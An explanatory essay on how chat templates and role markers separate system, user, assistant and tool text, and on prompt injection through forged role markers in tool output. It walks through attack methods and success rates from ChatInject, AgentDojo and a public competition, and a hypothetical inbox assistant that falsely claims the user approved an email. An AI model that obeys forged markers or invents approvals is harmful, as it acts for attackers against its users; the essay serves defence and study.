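# Should a language model's output share a format with trusted system messages?

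## How a conversation becomes one stream of text

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude wrap such a model in ordinary software. This software combines the standing instructions of the company that runs the service, the user's messages and any output from other programs into one sequence, which it passes to the model. Labels in the sequence mark the source of each passage. The software then adds the model's answer to the sequence under a separate label, so the answer is part of the model's input the next time it runs.

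This is convenient but carries an inherent risk. If the model writes in the format that trusted software uses for its messages, text that the model produced, or that merely passed through it, may look like a message from someone with more authority. One alternative is to give the model a narrower language, an *intent syntax*, in which it can request actions but cannot state that anyone has authorised them. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on what the labels consist of and who reads them.

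### Tokens, templates and roles

Models read and write *tokens*, units of text that average three or four characters in English. Each token has a number, and the model works with the numbers. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". It gives the vocabulary size as 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 stand for ordinary text. The format reserves the other three, called *special tokens*, for structure, and ordinary text is not supposed to produce them. One marks the end of a document, one opens a conversation turn and one closes it.

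Programmers keep a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a *role*, which labels its source. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model) and tool (results from other programs). A *chat template* is the set of rules that turns this list into one sequence of tokens. *Role markers* are the tokens that open or close a message and name its role.

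Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, which documents a family of its models, shows one short conversation both as a list of messages and as a single string. The list has three entries. The system entry contains the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The user entry asks for the temperature in London, and the assistant entry answers that it is 15 degrees and sunny. The string begins with a special token that opens a turn, followed by the word "system", a line break, the sentence about being helpful and a special token that closes the turn. The same two tokens then enclose the word "user" and the question about London, and after that the word "model", which is this template's name for the assistant, and the answer. (The printed version also contains a description of a weather tool and a request to use it.) In the string, only a few tokens separate the service's instructions from the user's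 question.

Markers differ from model to model. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compares two chat models that use different markers even though they share a base model. The guide warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A model responds to its markers because its training text contained them.

People originally typed the labels themselves. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that around 2020 a person who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" might get "What is 2+2?" back, because the model continued the text. So people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and the model, which had seen plenty of written dialogue, supplied an answer. In 2022, ChatGPT moved these labels into software, where users could not edit them. Users can still type the characters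 that spell a marker, but providers usually clean the input so that those characters arrive as several ordinary tokens instead of the one special token. The two may look identical on a screen, but the model receives different numbers. Ordinary text that resembles a role marker is called a *lookalike marker*.

Roles also have a rank. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, lists them from most weight to least as system, developer, user and assistant. (The developer is whoever builds an application on the model.) Ye and colleagues describe an ordering that puts tool output below the user. The *instruction hierarchy* is the trained rule that the model follows the higher-ranked role when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, on the company's rulebook for its models, describes this as giving every instruction an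 authority level. An earlier version of the rulebook, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat any instructions inside quoted passages, attached files and tool outputs as information. The model has to learn to follow all of this, because the template only inserts the labels.

### One cycle, with an email in it

An email assistant, for example, might have one tool that opens an email and another that sends a reply. Its user asks it to deal with the newest message. The *harness* is the software that builds the model's input, reads its output and runs its tools.

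The harness starts with the system message, descriptions of the two tools and the user's request. Many developers never see the template applied because they send these items to the provider as separate fields. Willison (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's fields end up in a single token stream, joined by special tokens, and Bolin similarly describes OpenAI's server turning the fields into a prompt. The template usually ends with the marker that opens an assistant turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

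The model then writes one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. Here it writes a request to open the newest email. It ends with a stop token, which signals the harness to stop generating. In Qwen's format, this is the same special token that closes every other turn.

At this point the harness has a run of text. Its *parser* turns this text into structured data, here the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. (OpenAI publishes a library for its Harmony format that both renders messages into tokens and parses the answer back into messages.) If the parser finds a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If it finds an ordinary answer, the harness shows it to the user and waits.

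The email then enters the stream as a tool result, under a role label that depends on the format. Qwen treats tool results as special user messages, so the outer label on a stranger's email is "user". Google tells developers to store tool results under the assistant role, which makes the label "assistant" or "model". Both formats also put markers around the result to show that it came from a tool.

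Then the model runs again on the whole sequence, including its own request to open the email. It may write a second tool call to send a reply, then a short message telling the user what it did. Bolin notes that within a turn the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so whatever the model has written stays in its input. Google, however, tells developers to remove the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, but to keep it between tool calls within one turn. Long conversations also have to be shortened eventually. An early version of OpenAI's agent did this by asking the model for a summary, which then replaced the conversation as the new input.

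So far the email has been harmless, but its sender can write anything, including a request to the assistant. *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow it as an instruction, and researchers measure it by *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security writer Schneier gives the example of an email assistant that obeys a message telling it to forward several of its owner's emails to an outsider and then delete the evidence. People make the same mistake. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, recalls a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should check it, but the secretary followed the email's instructions.

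### Commands and content on one line

Telephone engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They used *in-band signalling*, which means sending commands over the same channel as the content. In the American long-distance network of the 1960s, a tone of 2,600 hertz signalled to the equipment at the far end that a line was idle. Only the phone company's machines were supposed to produce the tone, but it travelled on the line that carried voices, and the receiving equipment responded to it regardless of its source. Callers who could produce the tone could therefore make calls without paying. One of them, John Draper, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it.

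AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but as Schneier explains, none of this fixed the general problem, because commands and voices still shared a path. Sending commands over a separate path did fix it. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, date the first link of a new signalling system to May 1976, between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. The system sent its commands over data links that were "completely independent of the communication paths used by customers" (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*). A later system on the same principle became standard in the 1980s, and whistling into the handset no longer had any effect.

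Schneier thinks language models have the telephone network's problem without its remedy, because the whole point of a model is that what it reads changes what it does. Telephone customers lost nothing when the commands moved to a separate channel, since their voices never needed to control the switch. But emails do need to influence the inbox assistant. If a sender asks to move a meeting to Thursday, a sensible reply depends on that request, and an assistant that ignored all such requests would be useless. Schneier expects that somebody will eventually find a way to separate data from commands. Until then, a good deal can still be moved out of the text stream, such as the record of who sent what and the decision about which actions may run.

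### What "sharing a format" can mean

People who object that a model shares a format with trusted software may be describing any of three separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

*Shared symbols* means that the model can produce the same symbols as the trusted software. Some overlap is unavoidable, because the model must write an end-of-turn token to stop. In the 2024 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the application always sets the role, while the model writes the content and the end-of-turn token and may also choose the recipient, such as a tool. The shared symbols can also be ordinary text. OpenAI's coding agent, as Bolin describes it, tells the model about its file and network permissions in a developer message, between a pair of plain-text tags. If the permissions change partway through, the harness appends another message in the same form. The model or the author of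 an email can write the same tags, so only the role marker around the message distinguishes the official version.

A *shared stream* means that the model's output sits in the same sequence as the trusted messages, even if the only special token the model can write is the one that stops it. This is the hardest feature to give up because, as Ye and colleagues stress, that sequence must hold all the information the model has beyond what training fixed in its weights. If its output were left out, the model would have no record that it had already answered the email. But keeping the output also keeps the model's mistakes in the sequence. One such mistake is the *self-authored turn*, text that the model writes as if it were a message from the user or the system.

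The remaining sense is *authority from text alone*. The problem is that the reader decides how much weight to give a passage from the passage itself, such as its markers or tone. An outsider can exploit this through *role spoofing*, a kind of prompt injection that passes text off as coming from a more trusted role. *Role confusion* is the model's own mistake about which role a piece of text came from, and it can happen without an attacker. The alternative to judging by the text is *provenance*, a record of where the text came from that software keeps separately from the text. The harness in the example has the information to keep such a record because it ran the tool that fetched the email.

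An intent syntax mostly addresses the problem of shared symbols, by limiting which requests the model can make to the software that acts on them. Those requests still go back into the stream, where a careless reader can still mistake them for something with more authority.

### Who reads the output

The harm from a misleading passage depends on its reader. Suppose the inbox assistant drafts a reply and, just before asking to send it, falsely writes that the user has approved the text.

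That sentence will be part of the model's input on its next turn. It carries the assistant label, which ranks lowest in OpenAI's order of roles, so a model that followed the labels strictly would not treat the sentence as proof that the user consented. Experiments can test whether models follow the labels this strictly.

Software also reads the output, starting with the parser. If the parser accepts only a tool name, a recipient and a body, it discards the false claim of approval. But if the tool call has an approval field and the harness accepts whatever the model writes there, the harness sends the email because of that claim.

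The last participant is whoever approves actions before they run, which may be the user or a second model. The user can remember not having approved anything, but a second model has only the text it is given. If that text includes the first model's claim and no separate record of what the user did, the second model cannot check the claim.

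## What current formats let a model write

The inbox assistant's false claim of approval appears under the assistant label. It would be harder to catch if the model could also write a user label and put the claim under that. The format determines whether the model can do this, because some formats let it write much more of the structure than others.

### ChatML

ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, was OpenAI's format for its early ChatGPT models. A GitHub user's copy of OpenAI's description, *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), shows that each message has contents and a header, which at that point held only the speaker's role. The same two special tokens mark the start and end of every message, whether it is the system message, the user's question or the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these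 tokens.

The software writes almost all of this structure. In OpenAI's example of a single request, the input ends with the opening token and the word "assistant", so the model starts inside a message that is already labeled. It only has to write the contents and the closing token. It never needs to write an opening token, though nothing in the format itself stops it from writing one after the closing token.

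edwardzjl's copy shows that there were two ways to write down a ChatML conversation. One is a list in which special tokens and text are separate kinds of entry, so if a user types the characters of a marker, they remain text. The other is a single string, which OpenAI labelled "unsafe", warning that it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". OpenAI compared the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a website form runs as a database command.

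OpenAI also hoped that labelling the source of each passage would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". In 2023 the labels could do little to prevent them. OpenAI had trained its models on only a few system messages, so examples in user messages influenced them far more. It suggested that developers whose system instructions failed try moving them to a user message. The format still spread. It is the default chat format for Hugging Face models, according to PyTorch's *ChatMLFormat*, part of the documentation for a machine-learning library.

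### Harmony

OpenAI published its guide to a newer format, Harmony, on 5 August 2025. Its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, use this format.

Harmony has more special tokens than ChatML. Modal, a cloud computing company, lists tokens that open a message, close it, and separate its header from its content. Others introduce a channel, mark the data type of a tool call's arguments, and mark the end of the final answer or a tool call. *Channels* separate messages by purpose: "analysis" is for private reasoning, "final" for the answer to the user, and "commentary" for tool calls and short notes to the user before a call.

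The model writes most of the header itself. In OpenAI's example, the input contains a system message, a developer message and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. As in ChatML, it ends with the opening token and the word "assistant", but the token that separates header from content is missing, so the model begins partway through a header. It might first name the analysis channel, write a few sentences of reasoning and close the message. It then opens a second message by writing the opening token and the word "assistant" itself. In this header it names the commentary channel, gives a weather function as the recipient and marks the arguments as JSON. It then writes the arguments and the token for a complete tool call. The harness runs the function and adds the result as a tool message. In OpenAI's guide, this message has the same kind of header, with "assistant" as the recipient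 and "commentary" as the channel.

gpt-oss regularly writes the token that opens system messages, and only the next word makes its message an assistant message. OpenAI trained the model to write "assistant" there, but the format alone does not stop it from writing "system" or "user". The recipient, a function's name after "to=", is also ordinary text. A format OpenAI sketched in 2024 had a special token just for the recipient.

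Even the rules for channels are text. The system message in OpenAI's example lists the three valid channels, requires every message to include one, and requires function calls to go to the commentary channel. Unless the harness adds a check, only training makes the model follow these rules. Users complain in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* that markup sometimes leaks into the output.

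### Stop tokens and masks

To write one token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually at random in proportion to them. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability in the simplest case is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Harmony has two stop tokens, one for a complete answer and one for a complete tool call. The ordinary closing token does not stop generation, because another message may follow. OpenAI tells developers to leave out the stop token when passing the output to the parser.

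A harness can also treat the opening token as a stop token, provided that the format never requires the model to write it. If the model then starts a user message, generation stops at the first token, which the harness can discard. Without this stop, the model goes on to write the role and the contents, and the markers it writes become input like any other.

A *token mask* acts before the software picks a token. It replaces the score of a forbidden token with minus infinity, so that the token's probability becomes zero and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose the closing token has a probability of 90 per cent, the opening token 2 per cent and all other tokens 8 per cent. Masking the opening token raises the closing token to 90/98, or about 92 per cent. The mask keeps the opening token out of the output but does not change the model. If something in the conversation made a user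 message a likely continuation, the model's scores before masking still reflect that.

Permanently masking the opening token works in ChatML, where the model never needs to write it. In Harmony, the model needs that token to move from its reasoning to its answer, so the harness would have to allow the token only between messages and then allow only "assistant" as the role. This is a simple case of grammar-constrained output.

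Masking a special token doesn't stop the model from spelling out a lookalike marker in ordinary tokens. This is dangerous if the harness saves the conversation as a single string and retokenizes it for the next request, because the spelled-out marker may become a special token. OpenAI's warning about ChatML concerned text from users, but it applies equally to text from the model.

### System messages that only the operator can send

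Developers who use Anthropic's Messages API send Claude a list of messages and do not have to handle tokens. They receive a response made of typed blocks, such as text or a tool request with the tool's name and input.

System instructions normally go in a separate field at the top. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how the operator, meaning whoever runs the application, can add more of them later. The reason to add a message instead of editing the field is mostly cost. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it, but only if the new request starts with exactly the same bytes. If the operator edits the field at the top, the whole conversation has to be processed again, but if they add a system message at the end, Anthropic can reuse everything before it.

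According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which covers the same feature in Amazon's cloud service, system messages do not appear in the content of the response. Claude can write a sentence that reads like a system message, but it arrives in a text block of an assistant message, so an application that keeps the blocks as received will not store it as a system message. AWS and Anthropic describe messages, not tokens, so this does not settle which special tokens Claude can sample.

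Anthropic's API restricts where system messages may go and rejects requests that break the rules. A system message that carries text must directly follow either a user message, including one that delivers tool results, or an assistant message that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. The next message, if there is one, must be an assistant message. The system message cannot come between a tool request and its result. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank user messages, and later system messages outrank earlier ones.

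These checks apply to position, not content, so a carelessly written application can still put a stranger's email in a system message. Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web content there, because doing so "gives that text operator-level authority".

Some system messages concern what the model is authorized to do. Anthropic's examples include telling the model that the user has changed an auto-approve setting, or that a new mode gives it standing consent to launch expensive workflows. A system message can also offer the model a tool or withdraw one. The model's response has no equivalent for any of this, so the model can request a tool but cannot add one to its own list.

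One recommended use of system messages is to relay what a user types while Claude is still running tools, with a sentence explaining that the user sent it. The user's words then carry the system label, and only that sentence identifies them as the user's. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic advises developers to put the user's words in the user message instead, after the tool result. It trained these models to resist prompt injection through tool results, so they may treat a genuine system message right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it.

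### Reminders in plain text

During a long task, a harness often needs to send the model reminders, such as a notice that a file has changed. In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added these as plain text to a user message or a tool result, inside tags that labeled them system reminders. The system prompt included a note that the software inserted these tags automatically.

A reminder in a user message has no role marker of its own, so anyone who can write its tags can imitate it. By contrast, OpenAI's coding agent puts its tagged permissions in a developer message, which has a separate role marker.

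Tagged reminders can also conflict with OpenAI's 2024 rule against following instructions in quoted text. The rule, as worded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, extends to text in XML, a data format built from tags, so a model that applied it strictly would not obey a tagged reminder. The harness therefore has to give the model an exception for the harness's tags, and anyone who copies those tags may benefit from it.

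Anthropic offers operators a system message that lasts for one turn, a feature still in beta. The application uses it to add a reminder after each batch of tool results. Once a later user message follows, the old copy stays in the message list, but the model no longer receives its text. The reminder therefore has a real system role label, and old copies don't accumulate in the model's context. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also says that developers should never put a notice from the harness in the same block as the user's words.

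### How much authority each label carries

The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the levels of authority an instruction can have. Root rules come from the document itself, and no message can override them. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, followed by guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any other message have no authority. This is stricter than ranking assistant messages last, because nothing the model has written counts as an instruction.

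The model is supposed to collect instructions from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages and give each one the level of the message that contains it. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level has replaced. It should ignore instructions anywhere else unless someone with authority has delegated that authority to them, for example by asking the model to follow the steps on a web page. It should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules.

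Under these rules, the inbox assistant's sentence about the user's approval has no authority as an instruction. The assistant label is even weak evidence of who wrote a message, because OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never produced.

But labels cannot settle every case. Suppose a user pastes an article without quotation marks, and the article ends with an instruction the user has not noticed. Formally, the instruction is unquoted text in a user message, so it has the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to recognize that the source is unclear and ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences. The company also recommends recording a task's limits, such as the allowed tools and the maximum cost, in a semi-structured form that the platform can check and enforce. Those limits would still apply if the model misjudged the pasted text.

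OpenAI published a newer edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the new edition also covers what a model infers about the user. The model should distinguish its inferences from what the user said, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed. The spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

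### The case for sharing a format

The main reason to let a model write in the trusted format, despite these risks, is training. If reasoning, tool calls and answers are all tokens in one format, developers can train the model on all of them together, using complete conversations and a single objective, predicting the next token. The model then learns from the same examples both to request a tool and to use the result. It also comes to depend on the format. OpenAI warns, for example, that gpt-oss will not work correctly without Harmony.

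Developers can teach a model the ranking of roles in the same way. OpenAI reports that training its models on conflicts between instructions with different levels of trust made them more responsive to safety specifications in system prompts and more resistant to prompt injection in tool outputs. This is a good reason to label the model's input consistently, but a weaker reason to let the model write every label, because a model can learn to respect system messages without producing them.

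Special tokens also make tool calls more reliable. If a user asks how the email tool works, the model may answer with an example of a call. When real calls begin and end with special tokens, the parser can distinguish the example from a real call. If calls were ordinary text, the parser would have to rely on wording or layout. Taking all special tokens away from the model could therefore make the system less safe. The benefit depends on everyone implementing the format the same way. A user complained in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* that the template supplied with gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's guide, mostly on tool calls.

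Another advantage is that a model using Harmony can reason, tell the user what it is about to do, call a tool and then answer, without the developer fixing the number or order of steps in advance. To do this, the model must be able to end one message and begin another, but it does not need to be able to begin a system message. Claude's responses can also combine reasoning, text and tool requests, and they do not include the system role.

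Finally, people sometimes need to discuss the markup itself. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, the company's assistant rejected files from a programmer's project for learning about language models because they contained the text of special tokens. One reply explained that the block was a deliberate protection against prompt injection. Another suggested replacing the characters with safe equivalents, as web pages do. The programmer, like anyone who wants help with a broken chat template, had a legitimate need for the model to read and write the characters of a marker. The model can do this in ordinary tokens as long as the software never converts those characters into the special token.

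## Role markers smuggled in through outside text

If software converts typed characters into special tokens, anyone whose text reaches the model can end one message and begin another. Suppose a stranger sends the inbox assistant an email whose body spells out the marker that closes a message, then the marker that opens a user message, then a request. The harness fetches the email and correctly stores it as one tool result. The chat template then joins all the messages into one string, where the stranger's markers are identical to the template's own. Next, the *tokenizer*, which turns text into token numbers, replaces every spelled-out marker with the matching special token. The model receives a tool result that ends early, followed by the stranger's request as a user message.

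The token numbers do not indicate who supplied each marker. The harness's list of messages still shows a single tool result, so a developer who inspects only that list will not see the extra boundary.

### One marker, two encodings

Developers can prevent this by encoding outside text so that it never produces a special token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, demonstrates this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its tokenizer turns the written assistant marker into a single special token, number 32001, by default, but changing one option makes it encode the same characters as six ordinary tokens.

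Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In a note with the same title, Karpathy described how the Llama 3 tokenizer, on the default settings of Hugging Face's library, turned a typed end-of-text marker into the real token. He thought that software should never look for special tokens in a string, and that developers should instead add them by number in separate code and encode everything else as plain text. He guessed that about half of the existing code had bugs related to this. ChatGPT could not repeat the characters of the end-of-text marker to him, perhaps because OpenAI's software deleted them.

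A year earlier, the security researcher Carlini had come across a chatbot bug that seemed to involve the same marker. He guessed that the chatbot's software stopped an answer only at the end-of-conversation token, while the underlying model also recognised an older end-of-document token.

### What libraries do by default

More than two years after Karpathy's note, the default he complained about is still in place. *Tokenizer*, the current documentation for Hugging Face's widely used library, says the option to split special tokens into ordinary ones is off unless the developer turns it on. The option has existed since August 2023.

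This setting is harder to use than it sounds because it applies to the whole string. If the template has already joined the messages, the tokenizer will break up the template's genuine markers along with the forged ones, and the model will receive no message boundaries. The developer has to encode each piece of outside text separately and then insert the real markers as token IDs. Willison hoped that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates did this, but wanted confirmation. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the function as returning a formatted sequence, which it can also tokenize. Formatting before tokenizing causes the problem, so a developer should test the result before trusting it.

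The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, can use a template and still distinguish its role markers from copies in outside text. Its template engine can label each piece of text as coming from the input or the template, and it keeps those labels when it joins the pieces. The tokenizer can then look for special tokens only in the template's pieces. This is a small example of provenance, since the label is stored separately from the text and an email's sender cannot write it. But the developer has to switch the feature on, and it does not suit every template. Some templates build a marker by putting the role name between two brackets, and because that name comes from the input, the finished marker no longer works as a special token.

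Minja, a template engine that began at Google, lists fixing the "glaring" prompt injection risks of current templates among its non-goals.

The first tokenizer from the French company Mistral wrote the markers around a user's message as ordinary text, so a user could type them too. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, every later version uses markers that exist only as token numbers. Mistral's documentation prints them as text so that people can discuss them, but its tokenizer never converts that text into a marker. This is safe by default for developers who use Mistral's tokenizer. Those who load the model through another library depend on how that library handles text.

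### Crashed servers

Inference servers, the programs that run a model for its users, also use some special tokens as signals, and they can fail when one appears unexpectedly. *Token Injection*, which Ding, Xu and colleagues presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that special tokens typed into an ordinary text message could crash several widely used servers. The servers took the tokens as a sign that the request included additional data, and failed when they tried to process data that wasn't there. A server may handle hundreds of users at once, so a single message could cut all of them off.

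The team also looked for ways to read or change other users' conversations. Automated tests found none, although the testers could not see inside the systems. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source server, fixed the crashes. Four other projects had not responded by the time of the talk, one said the problem was not a vulnerability, and Meta believed users could only crash their own service. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected.

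Ding and colleagues estimated that almost no open models use Hugging Face's built-in protection. They added that inference servers would not start with the option on. A server that relies on finding the template's markers in a string cannot simply turn that search off.

### How far the comparison with SQL goes

Karpathy, Ding and colleagues and OpenAI's early ChatML documentation all compare this problem to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command. For forged special tokens, the comparison holds at every step. A program pastes untrusted text into a string that also contains control symbols, and a second program reads the whole string with no record of who wrote which part. The fix is also the same. In a *parameterised query*, the website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database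 can never read that text as a command. Encoding an email separately from the template likewise keeps the email's text from being encoded as role markers.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the comparison with SQL injection fails beyond that point. A database executes instructions and stores data in separate operations, so the two can be kept apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, whatever text it receives. The post gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. That text needs no special tokens, so perfect encoding would deliver it to the model intact, and the model might still obey it.

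David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that lets someone without its privileges use them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but with a model the best they can do is make attacks less likely and limit the damage. He recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. The inbox assistant would then lose access to sensitive tools whenever it read a stranger's email.

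He also worries that the mistaken comparison will make developers complacent. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches. Forged special tokens could decline as SQL injection did if library authors change their defaults, but attacks like the hidden sentence in the CV would remain.

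### Testing agents with AgentDojo

Researchers measure these attacks with benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It tests tool-using agents in simulated applications, including a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace. The agent receives a legitimate task from a user, but one of the tools returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. The attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out every step of the attacker's task. The benchmark also measures *utility*, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes correctly, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

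In *ChatInject* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Chang, Jun and Lee measured how much forged role markers help an attacker. They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark whose attacks either do direct harm or steal data. In their tests, the attacker controls what one tool returns but sees neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions. They gave each agent the same malicious instruction once as plain text and once inside forged system and user markers copied from the agent's own template.

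Across six open-weight models, which anyone can download, plain-text attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and attacks with forged markers 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, the forged markers raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%. The attacks were worded the same with and without the markers, so the rise comes from the markers.

How much forged role markers helped an attack depended heavily on the model. On AgentDojo, attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 0.3% of the time as plain text and 51.4% of the time with forged markers. On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the success rate from 0% to 57.3% against GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator between messages. They suggest that explicit markers, which help a model follow a conversation, also give a forgery more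 authority.

They then had GPT-4.1 write fake seven-turn dialogues in which the attacker's request gradually came to seem like something the user wanted. As plain text, these dialogues succeeded about 8% of the time on InjecAgent and 20% on AgentDojo. With forged markers around each turn, they succeeded 52% and 39% of the time. Even without markers, the dialogues worked much better than a blunt instruction on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent they did worse until the markers were added.

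The attacks also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of tasks without an attack, 50.9% when a tool returned a plain-text attack, and 28.3% when the attack had forged markers.

Chang and colleagues tested several common defences: warning the model about injected instructions, putting delimiters around tool output and repeating the user's request after it. These gave little protection against forged markers, which still succeeded more often against Qwen-3 and Grok-3 than plain-text attacks did with no defence. Separate detection programs lowered the attacks' success rate, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged an attack, which often left the agent unable to finish its task.

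We can't tell from these numbers how much correct encoding would have helped. Chang and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies, so the encoding of the forged markers depended on those companies' software. Some markers may have reached a model as real special tokens and others as ordinary text.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people, choosing and adapting their own methods, made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

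Attackers often forged structure in the input, but this worked only slightly better than average. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 3.6% of the roughly 82,000 that included a fake system prompt. The success rate was 3.7% with fake user and assistant messages and 4.0% with fake delimiters, which make one section of the input appear to end and another begin. Attempts that gave the model a plausible reason for the harmful action succeeded 3.5% of the time.

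This is far from the sixfold rise that Chang and colleagues found on AgentDojo, but the two studies measured different things. ChatInject changed only the markers and kept the wording fixed. In the competition, a typical attempt combined about four strategies, so its figures don't separate out the effect of the fake markers. The figures also include participants' failed early drafts, and the requirement to hide the attack made success harder. The models differed too, and the Claude and GPT-5 models in the competition were generally more resistant than the open-weight ones. On the other hand, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, an advantage most real attackers lack.

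Forged structure looked more useful when Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks with fake delimiters or fake messages were among the three most effective kinds and worked about 30% of the time. Most of these attacks had first succeeded against the less resistant models, so the figure is a better measure of how well such attacks carry over from one model to another than of how often a new one would work.

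### Markers from the wrong model

Chang and colleagues also tested forged markers taken from a different model's template, as they had to for closed models, whose templates are secret. On AgentDojo, markers from gpt-oss raised attack success on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and markers from Grok-2 raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The attack was less effective on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only two of the seven templates they tried did better than plain text on AgentDojo, and by only about two percentage points, although all seven did better on InjecAgent.

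Careless encoding could still explain some of this. A company may use the same special tokens in its closed and open models, so a marker copied from gpt-oss might be a real marker for GPT-4o. That explanation fails for open models whose vocabularies are public. Qwen-3 has no special tokens spelled like those of gpt-oss, so its tokenizer can only turn them into ordinary text. Yet on AgentDojo these markers raised attack success on Qwen-3 from 17.5% to 36.0%. On InjecAgent, Llama 4's markers raised attack success on Kimi-K2 from 15.6% to 40.4%. The effect is unreliable, and on InjecAgent the gpt-oss markers made attacks on Qwen-3 less successful than plain-text attacks. In general, foreign markers worked better the more closely the target model's internal representation of them resembled its representation of its own markers.

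Damaged markers also worked. When Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters at random, many of the markers could no longer match a special token, but the attacks still outperformed plain text on all three models they tested. The advantage almost disappeared, though, when they replaced the letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, which a person would hardly notice but which produce quite different tokens.

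In the competition, too, the fake conversation that Dziemian and colleagues give as an example marks the speakers with simple tags in ordinary text. Correct encoding stops a stranger's email from producing a real message boundary, and there is no good reason to leave it out. But it works by turning forged markers into ordinary text, and Qwen-3 acted on another model's markers even though it received them as ordinary text.

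## Why models accept imitation markers

Even when an email's forged markers reach a model as ordinary tokens, the input still shows who sent what. To find the source of a sentence, the model can look back to the last special token that opened a message and read the role after it. For a sentence in the email, that role is "tool", however many imitation markers the email contains, because only the template can add a real opening token. (In Qwen's format, where a tool result sits inside a user message, the model also has to check the markers around the result.)

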